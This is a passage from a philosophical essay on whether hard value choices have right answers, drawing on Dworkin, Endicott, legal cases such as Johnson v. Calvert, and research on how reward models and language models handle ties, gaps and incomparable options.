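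Someone who thinks this dispute has no right answer could mean two things, which match the two kinds of gap. They could mean that it is false that the contract is valid and false that it is invalid, because a third category lies between the two, as middle age lies between youth and old age. Or they could mean that there is no third category, and that it is neither true nor false that the contract is valid.

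Dworkin argues against the third category by pointing to how lawyers talk. The law could recognise "inchoate" contracts, which judges may enforce or not as they think best, but lawyers have no such concept and treat "not valid" as the opposite of "valid". Concepts like validity exist to force a decision one way or the other. This is a good argument about contracts, but it doesn't apply to value. "Not better" doesn't mean "worse", so "better", unlike "valid", allows a third category.

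Against the other version, Dworkin argues that the law can be settled even when its wording is vague, because judges also have methods for interpreting vague words. For example, they could apply a vague statute only to cases its words undoubtedly cover, which would make Tom's contract valid. Dworkin also argues that a claim can be true even if no one could prove it to every rational person.

Dworkin imagines scholars who discuss Dickens's David Copperfield as if he were a real person, to show how an answer can exist without proof. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, and most questions about David have no answer. Under looser rules, they may also assert whatever best explains what Dickens wrote about him. Many more questions then have answers, although competent readers will disagree about some of them. A few still have none, such as whether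 David had type A blood, because nothing in the book makes either answer more likely. Dworkin thinks the law of a developed country resembles a very long novel read under the looser rules, and that two theories will therefore hardly ever fit it equally well.

A long novel may leave few ties between answers, but it may still leave gaps, where neither answer is better and the two are not equally good. Suppose two theories of contract law each explain some past decisions better than the other, and neither seems better overall. If they are tied, one more precedent for the first would make it the better theory, but if there is a gap between them, it might not. A growing body of law therefore makes ties unlikely without necessarily removing gaps. Dworkin allowed that a hard case might lack an answer because of some "incommensurability in moral theory", but he knew of no good argument that such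 cases exist.

### Finding no answer and showing that there is none

Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, gave a more general argument against anyone who believes in gaps. Suppose you have thought hard about whether abortion is wicked, and each side's arguments persuade you on some days but not on others. Dworkin argues that you are entitled to conclude only that you are uncertain, though many people in that position conclude that the question has no right answer.

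Someone who is uncertain whether a claim is true or false needs no support beyond not being convinced either way, and he can consistently think that it is one or the other. Calling the claim neither true nor false rules out both possibilities. It is therefore a further position that competes with "abortion is wicked" and "abortion is not wicked", and it needs an argument as much as they do.

Being unsure of the right answer and concluding that there is none also justify different conduct. The Catholic Church has argued that even people who are unsure whether a foetus is a person should oppose abortion, because abortion would be so terrible if it were one. This argument makes sense under uncertainty, but it cannot persuade someone who is convinced that the question has no right answer. An AI that mistook its uncertainty about the two futures for the absence of a right answer could stop investigating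 too soon.

Dworkin thought that some comparisons have no answer. He judged Picasso a greater artist than Braque, but thought that Picasso was neither greater nor less great than Beethoven, and that the two were not exactly equal. He treated the pairs differently because he saw an artist's achievement as a response to a particular tradition, which means that comparisons across traditions can only be rough. Rough comparisons may place Shakespeare above Jasper Johns, but they cannot rank the greatest figures of different arts. Dworkin admitted that he might change his mind about this. Still, it is the kind of reason he demands, because it uses an account of artistic achievement to explain why a ranking is missing.

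He found no such reason in the familiar remark that there are many values and no single life can contain them all. A young woman choosing between working as a public-interest lawyer in Los Angeles and living on a kibbutz in Israel already knows this, and she still wants to know which life would be better.

Someone who claims that several weightings are permissible for real futures also needs a reason to think that none of them is uniquely correct, and cannot just point out that nobody has found the correct one. But people who believe in an exact weight need a reason too. Guest (2016) defends Dworkin in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, arguing that anyone who denies that abortion is wrong accepts that it is permissible, so there is no neutral position. Even if this argument works for abortion, it does not work for comparisons, because someone can deny that Long Lives is better without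 accepting that Linked Minds is. Guest suspects that comparisons like that between Beethoven and Leonardo more often lack right answers.

Dworkin may also underrate what a failed search can show. Suppose you think it equally likely that a question has an answer and that it has none. A panel of judges would find the answer 80 per cent of the time if there were one, and would never announce one that didn't exist. If the panel finds nothing, the probability that there is no answer becomes

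0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

If the panel would have found an existing answer only 10 per cent of the time, its failure to find one raises the probability of a gap only from 0.5 to about 0.53. Failure is therefore good evidence of a gap only when the search would probably have found an answer if one existed. Someone comparing tea with coffee may be in that position, but nobody who has so far compared Long Lives with Linked Minds has been.

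### Vague laws and conflicting tests

Timothy Endicott's *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997) offers a positive argument of the kind Dworkin asks for. Endicott argues that vague language makes some of the law's requirements indeterminate, and that careful drafting cannot entirely prevent this. For example, an Ontario regulation forbade people in certain areas to take a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long. That is more precise than "large bullfrog", but it does not settle whether someone may take a frog with one tibia above that length and one below it.

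Endicott challenges Dworkin with a series of people accused of playing excessively loud music at raves. The first played it deafeningly, the last almost inaudibly, and each played it imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. A court must convict the first and acquit the last, so at some point it has to treat two defendants differently although nobody could hear any difference between their raves. The court therefore cannot treat like cases alike, as judges are supposed to do.

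Dworkin suggested that judges apply a vague law only where its words undoubtedly apply, so a court would acquit everyone whose music was not clearly too loud. But "clearly too loud" is also vague, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Dworkin had anticipated this objection. He replied that if every statement is true, false or neither, then any given statement either is true or is not, which leaves no further borderline cases. This reply requires a sharp line between the clear cases and the rest, and Endicott finds such a line no more believable than one between loud and quiet. An epistemicist could accept the line and add that Hercules knows where it is. There would then be a right answer about every rave, but human judges could not always find it.

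Asgeirsson argues in *A Puzzle About Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion* that two plausible claims are inconsistent, given some further plausible assumptions. The first is that judges have discretion to decide either way when it is indeterminate whether the law's words apply. The second is that people can in some sense know all the reasons they have. Endicott's rave example suggests how this problem could arise for a judge. If she can't tell where the borderline cases begin, she may not know whether she is free to choose.

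Other critics accept that principles belong to the law but deny that these principles lead to one answer. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral judgements are partly subjective, and that Dworkin brings this subjectivity into the law by making it depend on what is morally best. Dworkin can reply that scepticism about morality needs its own defence.

John Finnis's objection is harder to answer because it does not depend on such scepticism. Suppose one reading of the law fits past decisions better and another is morally sounder. Finnis argued that there is no common measure for weighing fit against soundness, so looking for the best reading overall is like looking for the English novel that is shortest and most romantic. The two readings are related in much the same way as the two futures.

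In his 1978 paper, Dworkin avoids trading one test against the other by using morality only when two theories fit equally well. But he says equal fit is extremely rare in developed legal systems, so morality would hardly ever matter, which cannot be what he wants. If a theory instead only has to fit well enough, someone must decide how well is enough. Finnis therefore gives good reason to expect some gaps in the law, but it applies only where the tests conflict and does not support the popular view that every controversial case lacks an answer.

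### Four instructions for judges

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* notes that every legal system must provide an authoritative way to resolve disputes over the effects of its language. Endicott concludes that judges have an independent duty to resolve disputes, even when the law doesn't determine who should win. His later book, *Vagueness in Law*, treats this duty as part of the rule of law.

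Article 4 of the French Civil Code of 1804 allows the state to prosecute a judge who refuses to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules in their decisions, so a judgment formally settles only the dispute before the court. Neither article implies that the law always contains an answer, because judges can have a duty to decide even when it does not.

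The Swiss Civil Code of 1907 acknowledges gaps more openly. Under article 1, a judge who finds no answer in the code or in custom must follow the rule she would make as a legislator, guided by accepted scholarship and earlier judgments. She therefore needs a rule she could defend for every similar case, not just the one before her, but the article leaves the choice of rule to her. This approach suits an AI better than the French one, since copies of one model are likely to treat similar requests alike even if nobody intended a policy.

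In 1790, revolutionary France told courts to consult the legislature whenever they thought they needed a law interpreted or a new one made, a procedure called *référé législatif*. The revolutionaries distrusted the judges of the old regime and wanted elected representatives to make the law. But judges could use the procedure to avoid awkward decisions, and the parties had to wait while a busy assembly considered their case. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, who helped draft the Civil Code, also argued that legislators ruling on a dispute between individuals were as easy to mislead as a court. Article 4 of the Code ended voluntary referral. A compulsory form, for cases where lower courts kept defying the highest court, survived with changes until 1837.

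These objections mainly concern disputes between particular people who need a decision soon. Whether everyone should live for 1,000 years or share memories is a general question about the future, much closer to the questions legislatures ordinarily decide.

A court can also declare that it has no answer, which lawyers call a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the United Nations General Assembly on whether international law allows states to threaten or use nuclear weapons. It found that doing so would generally be unlawful, but said it could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when the survival of a state was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these conclusions, and the president's casting vote carried them. Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented, objecting that a court's job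 is to apply general principles to specific situations.

Dworkin's distinction reveals another weakness in the paragraph. The Court attributed its silence both to the current state of the law and to the facts at its disposal, so it is unclear whether the Court was uncertain about an existing answer or believed there was none. Resolving uncertainty would require more evidence or argument, whereas filling a gap in the law might require a treaty. The Court could leave the question open because it was only giving advice, and no litigants were waiting for a judgment.

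### One child and two possible mothers

In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), California's Supreme Court had to decide which of two women was a child's mother. Crispina Calvert could not carry a child after a hysterectomy, but she could still produce eggs. She and her husband Mark agreed to pay Anna Johnson $10,000 to carry an embryo made from Crispina's egg and Mark's sperm. The two sides fell out during the pregnancy, and each went to court to claim the child. Under a 1975 statute, a woman could establish that she was a child's mother by proving that she had given birth to it or by genetic evidence. Anna could prove that she had given birth, and Crispina had the genetic evidence.

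Nobody disputed these facts, and the majority accepted that both women had presented the kind of evidence the statute required. But it held that a child could have only one natural mother in California, and rejected the American Civil Liberties Union's suggestion that this child had two. The majority therefore decided between the claims by looking at what the women had intended. Crispina had set out to bring a child into the world and raise it as her own. Anna had agreed to help, and the child would not have existed without the Calverts' plan. The court ruled that when one woman gives birth to a child and another is genetically related to it, the mother is the one who intended to raise the child.

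The case fits Hart's account well. The legislators of 1975 had not chosen between birth and genetics because they had not foreseen that a woman could give birth to another woman's genetic child. Dworkin could reply that the majority argued from principles and did not simply choose, but Justice Joyce Kennard also argued from principles and reached a different conclusion. She thought the test of intention neglected both the pregnant woman's contribution and the child's welfare, and would have asked which woman's parenthood was in the child's best interests. The statute required neither test, and each reflects something people already valued in parenthood. The majority had reasons for its choice, so it did not merely pick, but those reasons may not have been strong enough to make Kennard's answer wrong.

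The decision also gave later judges a new reason to draw on. In 1998, a California appeal court considered the case of a couple who had separated after arranging for a surrogate to carry an embryo made from donated egg and sperm. The trial judge had concluded that the child had no legal parents. The appeal court reversed this and held that the couple were the parents, relying partly on the test of intention.

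The 1993 court in *Johnson* faced a hard choice between Anna and Crispina partly because it allowed a child only one mother. California later changed that assumption. In 2005 the state's Supreme Court accepted that both of a child's parents could be women, and since 2014 judges have been able to recognise more than two parents if a limit of two would harm the child. Before an AI chooses between two futures, people should similarly check whether the choice is as forced as it looks.

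### Whether an AI is in a judge's position

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Nicholas Caputo argues that judging has the same structure as getting AI systems to follow human values. A judge extends the pattern of earlier cases to a new one, and a language model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt. The earlier cases or training data may support several extensions, so something else has to guide the choice. Caputo pairs Dworkin's theory with methods that train a model on written principles, and Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy with methods that give a model worked cases. He also cites newer technical work by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, who evaluated the use of precedents in decisions by people and language models.

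The comparison explains well why instructions to an AI leave some cases unsettled. The people who write them, like those who banned vehicles from the park, don't know all the future facts and haven't fully decided what they want. The comparison explains less well what authority past examples have over an AI. Precedent can bind a judge to follow a decision she disagrees with, because a court had the power to make it. Training data contain jokes, lies and mistakes alongside considered judgements, and a model that continues the most common pattern is not following anyone's ruling. Developers could give a model a selected set of past decisions, but people would still have to agree on who should select them.

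Judges also publish their reasons, which, as Caputo notes, inform later decisions. A language model can write reasons too, but they may not be what produced its answer. Hart considered the same doubt about judges, who might decide by hunch and then choose a rule to justify the result. He thought a judge really accepts a rule if she cites it when challenged, follows it in other cases and criticises departures from it, including her own. Developers can test a model similarly, by varying the features it cites as reasons and checking whether its answers change accordingly.

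A losing party can often appeal a judge's decision, and a legislature can change the law for later cases, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer may be able to do little more than ask again. Developers could create something like an appeal, with human reviewers and a public record of rulings that later models had to follow. This would make an AI considerably more like a judge for everyday decisions, but it would help much less with an irreversible change such as Linked Minds.

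It is harder to give an AI a judge's public authority. A constitution gives judges their office, and other people can remove them from it. Dworkin's 1978 paper distinguishes discretion that the law deliberately grants from discretion that a judge has because the law does not settle the case. Even when using the second kind, the judge has a public duty to settle the dispute. The public has made no comparable decision to have an AI choose how everyone will live. An AI that worked out the best theory of human values and acted on it would resemble Dworkin's imaginary judge Hercules, who has nobody to persuade, more than a real judge.

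The reason for making judges decide may not apply to an AI either. If the California court had refused to rule, the child would have had no settled legal mother, and whoever was looking after the child would have won by default. A driverless car that must brake or swerve is in a similar position, because doing nothing also affects the people on the road. An AI considering Long Lives and Linked Minds would be in that position only if waiting meant losing one of the futures.

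## Whether an AI can tell a hard choice from a tie or from ignorance

A judge who finds no answer in the law may not know whether there is none or she has missed it. An AI comparing the two futures has the same difficulty, and it may also mistake the lack of an answer for a tie. Most systems learn human preferences from data that do little to distinguish these cases.

### What a reward model learns from forced choices

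Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers from which a person had to pick one. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, explain that this training commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden quality score r:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the prediction rises to 73 per cent, and if A scores 2 points higher, it rises to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly.

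If people split evenly between Long Lives and Linked Minds, as in the poll imagined earlier, the formula can produce that result only by giving the two futures the same score. Equal scores are correct if everyone thinks the futures are tied, but wrong if people were guessing, disagreed or faced a gap.

Asking the same people to choose again, this time between Linked Minds and a version of Long Lives with one extra year, can reveal some of these mistakes.

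| Reason for the even split | Expected share for Long Lives with the extra year |
|---|---|
| The futures are tied | Nearly everyone |
| There is a gap between them | About half |
| People lack facts | About half |
| People disagree | About half |

A small improvement therefore separates a tie from everything else. Repeating the question can help identify disagreement, since Ana and Ben would each give the same answer every time. But a small improvement doesn't separate a gap from ignorance, because someone who wonders whether people would be miserable after their third century has no reason to change her answer when offered one more year. To find out whether she faces a gap, we would have to give her the missing facts and see whether she reached a verdict, and nobody has those facts.

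Even with the second question, a Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a gap. Suppose Linked Minds gets 50 per cent of the vote against either version of Long Lives, 99 per cent of people prefer the improved version to the original, and each pair gets equally many votes. No three scores fit these results, because the even votes would require both versions to have the same score as Linked Minds, and therefore the same score as each other. The best fit ranks Linked Minds between the two versions, about 0.74 points below the improved one and 0.74 points above the original. It predicts that 68 per cent of people would choose the improved version over Linked Minds, although only 50 per cent did, and that 81 per cent would choose it over the original, although 99 per cent did.

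### Wang's identification problem

Wang argues that better data would not be enough, because AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify options as incommensurable, his term for options that are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other. An agent that adds up weighted scores, like the driverless car's planner, is built on the assumption that any set of options can be completely ranked.

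Another method, Pareto optimisation, discards only those options that some other option matches or beats on every count. It keeps both Long Lives and Linked Minds, but it would also keep both if Long Lives scored 12 for length and was therefore better on every permissible weighting. In Wang's example, nobody would find it hard to choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, but the method keeps both options because the cake offers something that preventing the Holocaust doesn't.

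Pareto optimisation can't distinguish incomparable options from tied ones either. A shopper may value three apples and four oranges the same as one apple and seven oranges, and the method would keep both baskets, just as it would if she couldn't compare them. *The Specification Trap* adds that such methods only postpone the weighing of values. To act, the system still needs a weighting, an arbitrary choice or a person's decision.

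An AI might instead look for hard choices by measuring its own entropy, which rises as it spreads its probabilities more evenly. A 50:50 split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 10:90 split has about 0.47. Wang objects that the split could be even because the system lacks information or because the options are equally good. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the Bradley-Terry scores.

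To show why this matters, Wang imagines that all experts in ethics agree about which values matter and that several ways of weighing them are acceptable. No uncertainty or disagreement remains, but an agent with one fixed set of weights would still misrepresent their view. He also suggests that people would distrust an agent that never found a choice hard, as they might distrust Sartre's student if he had decided without difficulty. This worry seems weaker because, as Wang notes, people already rely on ordinary software that can't identify gaps.

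One remedy would be to let people label options as incommensurable when they give feedback. Wang doubts that most people could tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and thinks a small group of trained experts would not represent the public. But people don't need to understand the concept to answer small-improvement questions. Developers could ask about the original and slightly improved versions of an option, and work out from the answers whether the person considered the options tied. This would take three comparisons instead of one, and developers would still have to rule out ignorance.

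### A group of reward models that must agree

Wang proposes using a group of reward models that differ only in how they weight values. If they all score the same option highest, the AI prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the AI is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard. He takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person with conflicting rankings to a jury.

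Three such models could weight length of life at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows how far Long Lives leads Linked Minds on each model, with a minus sign where it trails.

| Long Lives' score for length | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Hard choice |
| 9.01 (one extra year) | −0.996 | 0.005 | 1.006 | Hard choice |
| 12 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | Long Lives is better |

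The group passes the small-improvement test because its models still rank the options differently after the extra year is added. The group could also be quite small. With only two values, one model at each end of the permissible range of weights is enough, since any option that wins at both ends also wins at every weight in between.

The meaning of a disagreement between models depends on why they differ. If developers trained one model on Ana's choices and the other on Ben's, it would reflect a divided population. If they trained each model on a different small sample of the same person's choices, it might only show that they needed more data. In Wang's group, a disagreement indicates a gap because the builders have already decided that several weights are permissible. He contrasts this with robust optimisation, a technique for acting well when the correct weights are unknown. But a group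 could contain the same weights and give the same output under either interpretation, so the right interpretation cannot be determined from the models alone.

Builders could still distinguish some cases of ignorance from gaps by varying the facts and the weights independently. Suppose Long Lives' score for length depends on whether people stay curious for centuries. It might be 7 if they become bored, 9 if they are sometimes bored and 12 if they stay curious.

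| Forecast | Winner at weight 0.4 | Winner at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bored (7) | Linked Minds | Linked Minds |
| Sometimes bored (9) | Linked Minds | Long Lives |
| Curious (12) | Long Lives | Long Lives |

An AI that had narrowed the forecasts to 7 and 12 would know that its only problem was ignorance, because either forecast would settle the choice. If it became certain of 9, more research into boredom would not help. Separating these cases is more informative than a single measure of confidence, which would mix both kinds of disagreement. But a philosopher like Regan, who thinks that one option is always better or the two are equal, even when nobody can tell which, would treat the correct weight as another unknown fact. To him, the middle row would show ignorance as well. The table can't be used to refute him, since the builders decided in advance which columns to count as permissible.

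Wang presents the group as an untested conceptual proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model.

### Goodman's hard limits and today's language models

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory of parity, that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". He argues that every machine-learning system needs an objective function, which reduces a problem to a single number for the system to raise or lower. If two options are on a par, giving each a single number cannot represent how they compare.

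Goodman also argues that observing people's choices wouldn't reveal which ones are hard. If Alice takes apple pie over lemon sorbet, an economist would normally infer that she likes the pie at least as much, and predict that she will choose it again if it comes with whipped cream, which she likes. But if the two desserts are on a par, she could take the sorbet next time without any change in her tastes. He adds that hard choices can be small as well as momentous, so a designer can't easily list them beforehand.

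Goodman's argument works against a system that ranks options by one score and acts on the ranking, but not against machine learning in general, because the number used to guide training doesn't have to be a score for the options. Developers can train a program to sort pairs into "better", "worse", "equal" and "none of these" by penalising it for each wrong label. The penalty is a single number, but the program's answers don't form a complete ranking. Wang's group of reward models is another counterexample, if it works. Both examples are about identifying hard choices, so Goodman could still be right that only people should settle them.

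Language models make his claim look less plausible. A current model can readily call the choice between Long Lives and Linked Minds hard and explain what each future offers. Wang accepts this and criticises Goodman and Chang for ignoring it, although Goodman wrote before ChatGPT. But Wang denies that a language model identifies hard choices in the full sense, because it predicts what a decision-maker would say and does not weigh objectives of its own. He thinks this also applies to models that act as agents.

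Wang may be right about what happens inside a model, but a user mainly needs to know whether it labels the right cases "hard". Wang objects that choices alone can never show this, because incommensurability concerns how options compare in value. But the small-improvement test, which he uses himself, distinguishes a tie from a gap in an agent's preferences using only the agent's choices. Researchers can therefore check at least some of a language model's statements about hard choices against its behavior.

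### Experiments on completeness

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of whether language models have complete preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to compare them in pairs. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

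Larger models were more decisive and more consistent, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of more complete preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing answers by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, so these models' answers were far from random.

But decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness when a model has no way to decline. An AI that filled every gap by giving length of life a weight of 0.52 would be perfectly decisive and would never produce a cycle. The study shows that a complete ranking describes these models' forced choices well, but not whether the models would have reported gaps if they could. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead uses "completeness" to mean the probability that a model picks one of the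 options on the menu, and interprets an even split as indifference.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing one. Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral in this way. The researchers also compared each model's ranking of the values with its forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the abstract values. This suggests that many of the forced answers about abstract values had been noise.

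The neutral answers don't show how many gaps there were. "Depends" may be the right answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy only because the question leaves out the circumstances. "Equal" may mean a tie or be the closest available label for a gap. Slightly improving one of the options would help to distinguish a tie from a gap.

*Incoherent Values?*, a preprint from the MINT Lab, comes closer to such a test. It varies options in small steps and counts a model as incoherent if it prefers an improved option A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. These preferences would be incoherent if the model really had all three. But an agent with a gap between B and both versions of A could produce the same pattern if it had to choose every time. If it tossed a coin for each comparison with B, it would choose A over B and B over A+ in a quarter of trials. To tell incoherence from a gap, researchers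 would have to let the model decline to choose and see whether the cycles disappeared.

### Several rankings inside one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model's inconsistent choices may come from several consistent rankings. They had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

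The researchers found that one ranking with random noise could not explain the pattern of choices. They then fitted a mixture of rankings, each with its own version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here α is the probability that the model picks at random. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the mixture needed effectively one ranking to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices, nearly three to fit Qwen 3.6 35B's, and about 2.6 to fit those of human participants.

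These rankings look a lot like the members of Wang's group, but a disagreement between them is not necessarily a gap, because it can also be a sign of ignorance. In the factual tasks, Qwen 2.5 14B needed about three rankings for city populations and four and a half for half-lives, although each question has a right answer. The statistic that Chawla and colleagues use to detect inconsistency is not designed to find gaps. It would be zero for the votes on Linked Minds and the two versions of Long Lives, because it checks each triple only in order of the items' average success.

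### Questions with no answer

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models detect when a question about someone's preferences has no answer. Suppose a person ranks four books from best to worst as a, b, c and d. This ranking doesn't determine whether she would prefer a and d together or b and c together. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model nearly always answered such questions by favouring the bundle with the best single item, even when it had only that item and the other bundle had twenty. Their answers seldom mentioned that they relied on an assumption.

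Offering an explicit "not enough information" option on questions about whether one item ranked above another helped Gemini recognise unanswerable cases, but it led Claude to choose the option even when the answer followed from what it had been told. So a model that says "I can't tell" more often isn't necessarily better at recognising when it lacks the information to answer.

The person in these questions may have a firm preference between the bundles that she hasn't stated, so the models failed to recognize their own ignorance of her preference rather than a gap in her values. Newer models may also do better. Still, the habit Hosseini and colleagues found would be harmful where there is a real gap, because an AI that compared futures by their best single feature would treat one value as if it trumped the rest.

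### Discretion when principles conflict

Buyl and colleagues studied cases in which written principles don't settle which of two answers is better. They took pairs of answers from two public datasets used for safety training and had GPT-4o judge each pair against 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". They called a pair a consensus if at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, a conflict if two principles favoured different answers, and an indifference if no principle favoured either. Conflicts made up 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs.

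Where there was a consensus among the principles, the human annotators who had originally compared the answers went against it in 28.9 per cent of cases in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that these annotators had more likely misread or ignored the principles. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, or the annotators may have cared about something the 21 principles left out.

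Wang points out that a conflict between principles need not be a gap. In the choice between the two futures, a principle favouring longer lives conflicts with one favouring connection whether Long Lives scores 9 or 12 for length, but at 12 there is a verdict. The study also counts an annotator as indifferent whenever she prefers neither answer, which covers both a tie and a gap. The figures therefore show how often the principles leave people room to decide, but not how often that room exists because the values themselves give no verdict.

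The study also casts doubt on whether a language model would learn from a reward model which choices are hard. On the first dataset, the reward models the researchers trained ordered 14 to 21 per cent of pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. The language models they then trained with those reward models did so for 44 per cent of pairs in one case and 71 per cent in the other, slightly more than before that training. Even if Wang's group identified gaps perfectly, developers would have to check that a system trained using the group's work also identified them.

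### Chang's prototypes

Chang's project at Oxford is trying to build systems that recognise hard choices from the start. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, the project lasts one year and uses simplified "toy" models. Chang leads it with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine, who developed the classic supervaluationist account of vagueness.

In one strand, a recruitment system would apply an employer's criteria to job candidates and flag a hard choice when two of them are on a par. The hiring committee would then say which values matter most for the post, and its answer would change how the algorithm handled later candidates. In another strand, the team is building an app based on a language model. A user describes a choice, and the app assesses whether it is hard, goes through the values involved and asks what she is willing to commit to. Goodman leads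 a separate project to help senior American and British military commanders recognise hard choices in war games and operations.

The Faculty's description sets out these plans but reports no results. Recruitment would be a good place to test them, because a committee can interview candidates again to learn more, which nobody can do with Long Lives. Researchers could give the system pairs of candidates who are equally good, pairs on which the committee stays undecided after learning everything it asked for, and pairs with important information missing. They could then add one small achievement to a candidate's record and see which flags disappeared. A system that flagged all three kinds of pair alike would still usefully draw people's attention, but its flags wouldn't show whether they should do more research or make up their minds.

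## Referring the choice back to people

When an AI reports that it can't find a verdict between Long Lives and Linked Minds, it may ask people to decide. The reason the verdict is missing determines what people can do that the AI can't.

### What people can add

If the AI lacks only facts, people may supply them. A capable AI may know more biology than anyone, but a couple married for fifty years know things about closeness that they have never written down. People can also take part in research.

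If the choice is hard because of vagueness, people can stipulate a boundary. For example, a town's residents could limit shared thought to ten hours a day and live under that rule. On Schoenfield's and Sud's accounts of moral words, though, the rule wouldn't settle which life is better.

If the futures are on a par, Chang thinks people can do more than pick one, because they can commit to a future and so create a reason for it. If the futures are incomparable, people can only pick one, as the AI could have done, though unlike the AI, they may have the authority to do so.

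Chang herself would refer fewer cases to people. *Human in the Loop!* argues that a coin toss is always "intrinsically" permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, meaning that nothing in how the options relate rules it out. Her reasons are that someone who is uncertain is choosing between two black boxes, that incomparable options lie outside the scope of rational choice, and that anyone may make a vague concept more precise in either direction. The only case in which she thinks a coin toss is never intrinsically permissible is when the options are on a par. Her view of uncertainty seems wrong, because people can often find out more about the options. A doctor who doesn't know which of two drugs suits her patient shouldn't toss a coin if a blood test would tell her.

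### Committing and drifting

On Chang's view, the reasons the world gives a person can fail to settle what she should do. She can then commit to a feature of one option, which makes that option more valuable. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports an example from a talk Chang gave at Oxford in February 2025. Someone could share her life with Tom, Dick or Harry, who are on a par. By committing to Harry, she makes him the best partner for her. She could also drift, perhaps by moving in with Harry because her lease was ending. She would still have chosen him intentionally, but he would be no better for her than Tom or Dick. Chang told Cherwell that drifting "would be a shame", which is milder than calling it a mistake.

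Engineers already keep humans "in the loop" by letting them launch a weapon or abort an attack. Chang wants people to enter the loop at hard choices. In a passage that Wang quotes, Chang proposes that "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". The machine might be able to predict how a person would commit, but according to Cheng, Chang thinks its values will diverge from that person's if the person never actually commits.

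One objection is that this looks like self-persuasion. If Ana can make Long Lives the better future for herself by committing to it, people could seemingly talk themselves into anything. Chang can reply that a commitment settles a choice only when other reasons have run out, so nobody can make 1,000 years of pain a good option by committing to it. Also, people who persuade themselves usually come to believe that Harry was the better match all along, whereas a commitment is supposed to change what is true from then on.

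People also create reasons through promises, contracts and the binding decisions of a meeting, and Laitinen and Sahlgren compare commitments with these in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*. They ask why the power to create reasons should matter only between options on a par, since people can also promise to do what they already had good reason to do. Chang could answer that a commitment always adds a reason, but that this reason seldom makes a difference when other reasons already favour one option. Another weakness of the comparison with promises is that a promise binds because somebody else can hold you to it. A person who commits only to herself can release herself whenever she likes, which makes her commitment hard to distinguish from a firm preference.

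Laitinen and Sahlgren also warn that creating a reason may only move the hard choice elsewhere. Suppose people commit to Linked Minds. This might add 1.2 points to Linked Minds' total on every weighting, or it might rule out every weight on length above 0.45. The table shows the length scores at which Long Lives wins or loses outright in each case.

| | Long Lives loses on every weight below | Long Lives wins on every weight above |
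|---|---|---|
| Before the commitment | 7.33 | 11.5 |
| Commitment adds 1.2 points to Linked Minds | 9.33 | 14.5 |
| Commitment excludes weights above 0.45 | 10.11 | 11.5 |

Both commitments settle the original choice, in which Long Lives scores 9. But if someone then offers a version of Long Lives that scores 11, people face a gap again. The kind that adds points even widens the gap, from about 4.2 points to about 5.2.

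### Whether a machine could commit

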